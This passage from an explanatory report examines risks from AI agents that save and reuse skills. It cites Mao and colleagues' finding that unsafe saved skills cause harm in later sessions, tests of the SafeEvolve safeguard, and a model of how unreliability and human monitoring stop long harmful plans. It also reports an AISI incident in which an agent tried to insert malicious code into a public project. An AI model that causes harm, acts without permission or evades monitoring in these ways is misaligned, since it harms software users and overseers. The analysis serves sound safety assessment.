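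All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In two combinations that they studied more closely, three harmful tasks were enough to raise the average rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%.

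Saving skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but in 17 it also made agents complete more harmful tasks. An assessor who chose a method only by how useful it made the agent could therefore choose a dangerous one. Poor retrieval sometimes prevented harm. With one method, the agent OpenClaw wrote unsafe skills that were meant to apply widely, but never retrieved them in the new session. Better retrieval, which developers want for ordinary work, could remove that accidental protection.

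These rates don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use. The researchers built the tasks around patterns that had already produced unsafe skills or later harm in a screening test, and nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were harmful. The comparison with harmless training tasks is still good evidence that saved skills can carry harm into later work.

Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard, SafeEvolve, which checks skills when an agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. With OpenClaw and two skill-writing methods, SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve useful steps had a harm rate of 5.3% and completed 52.0% of the harmless tasks. Much of the improvement may not have depended on the safety checks, because a control that managed skills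 the same way but judged them only by usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and completed 72.0% of the harmless tasks.

### How much protection unreliability offers

Unreliability is a barrier to long harmful plans. In another invented example, an agent that must get 300 steps right, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each, would succeed in about 5% of attempts. It might try again, but each failure gives people a chance to notice. The last column of the table assumes that people have a 20% chance of noticing each failed attempt, and that they stop the agent for good once they notice one.

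| Chance of a fatal error per step | Success in one attempt | Success before people stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 93% |

At the higher error rate, unreliability and monitoring together stop the agent four times out of five. With a tenth as many errors, the same monitoring stops it only about one time in fifteen, so this protection could weaken quickly as models improve. The example assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the agent's chances if a false lesson in its memory makes it fail the same way every time.

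Agents already show signs of getting better at using notes and keeping track of long jobs. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that access to stored notes improved Claude Fable 5's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved the older Opus 4.8's. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a way for Codex to preserve and retrieve information when the context window fills up, where earlier models relied on compaction. Both changes address weaknesses that would make a long harmful plan fail, though neither shows that an agent could carry one out.

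Chen and colleagues note that the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness. An assessment that used one harness could therefore also become outdated when someone builds a better one.

A human could also remove the barrier by repairing an agent's mistakes, as engineers did when they rewrote a faulty guideline for IBM's agent. Someone who wanted to cause harm could do the same. The threat would then combine misuse with independent action by the AI system, and a test in which the agent works alone would understate it.

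A reliable test of success can replace much of what a helper does. The barrier is therefore likely to be weaker in cybersecurity, where an attempt to break into a system usually gives a quick, clear result, than in work that depends on slow laboratory experiments or on judging how people will react. An agent acting without permission may also find it harder to get feedback, since it can't openly ask people to check its work.

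In the AISI incident, though, a vigilant maintainer stopped the most serious attempt by refusing malicious code that an agent had tried to add to a public software project. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and that it had depended on people rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.
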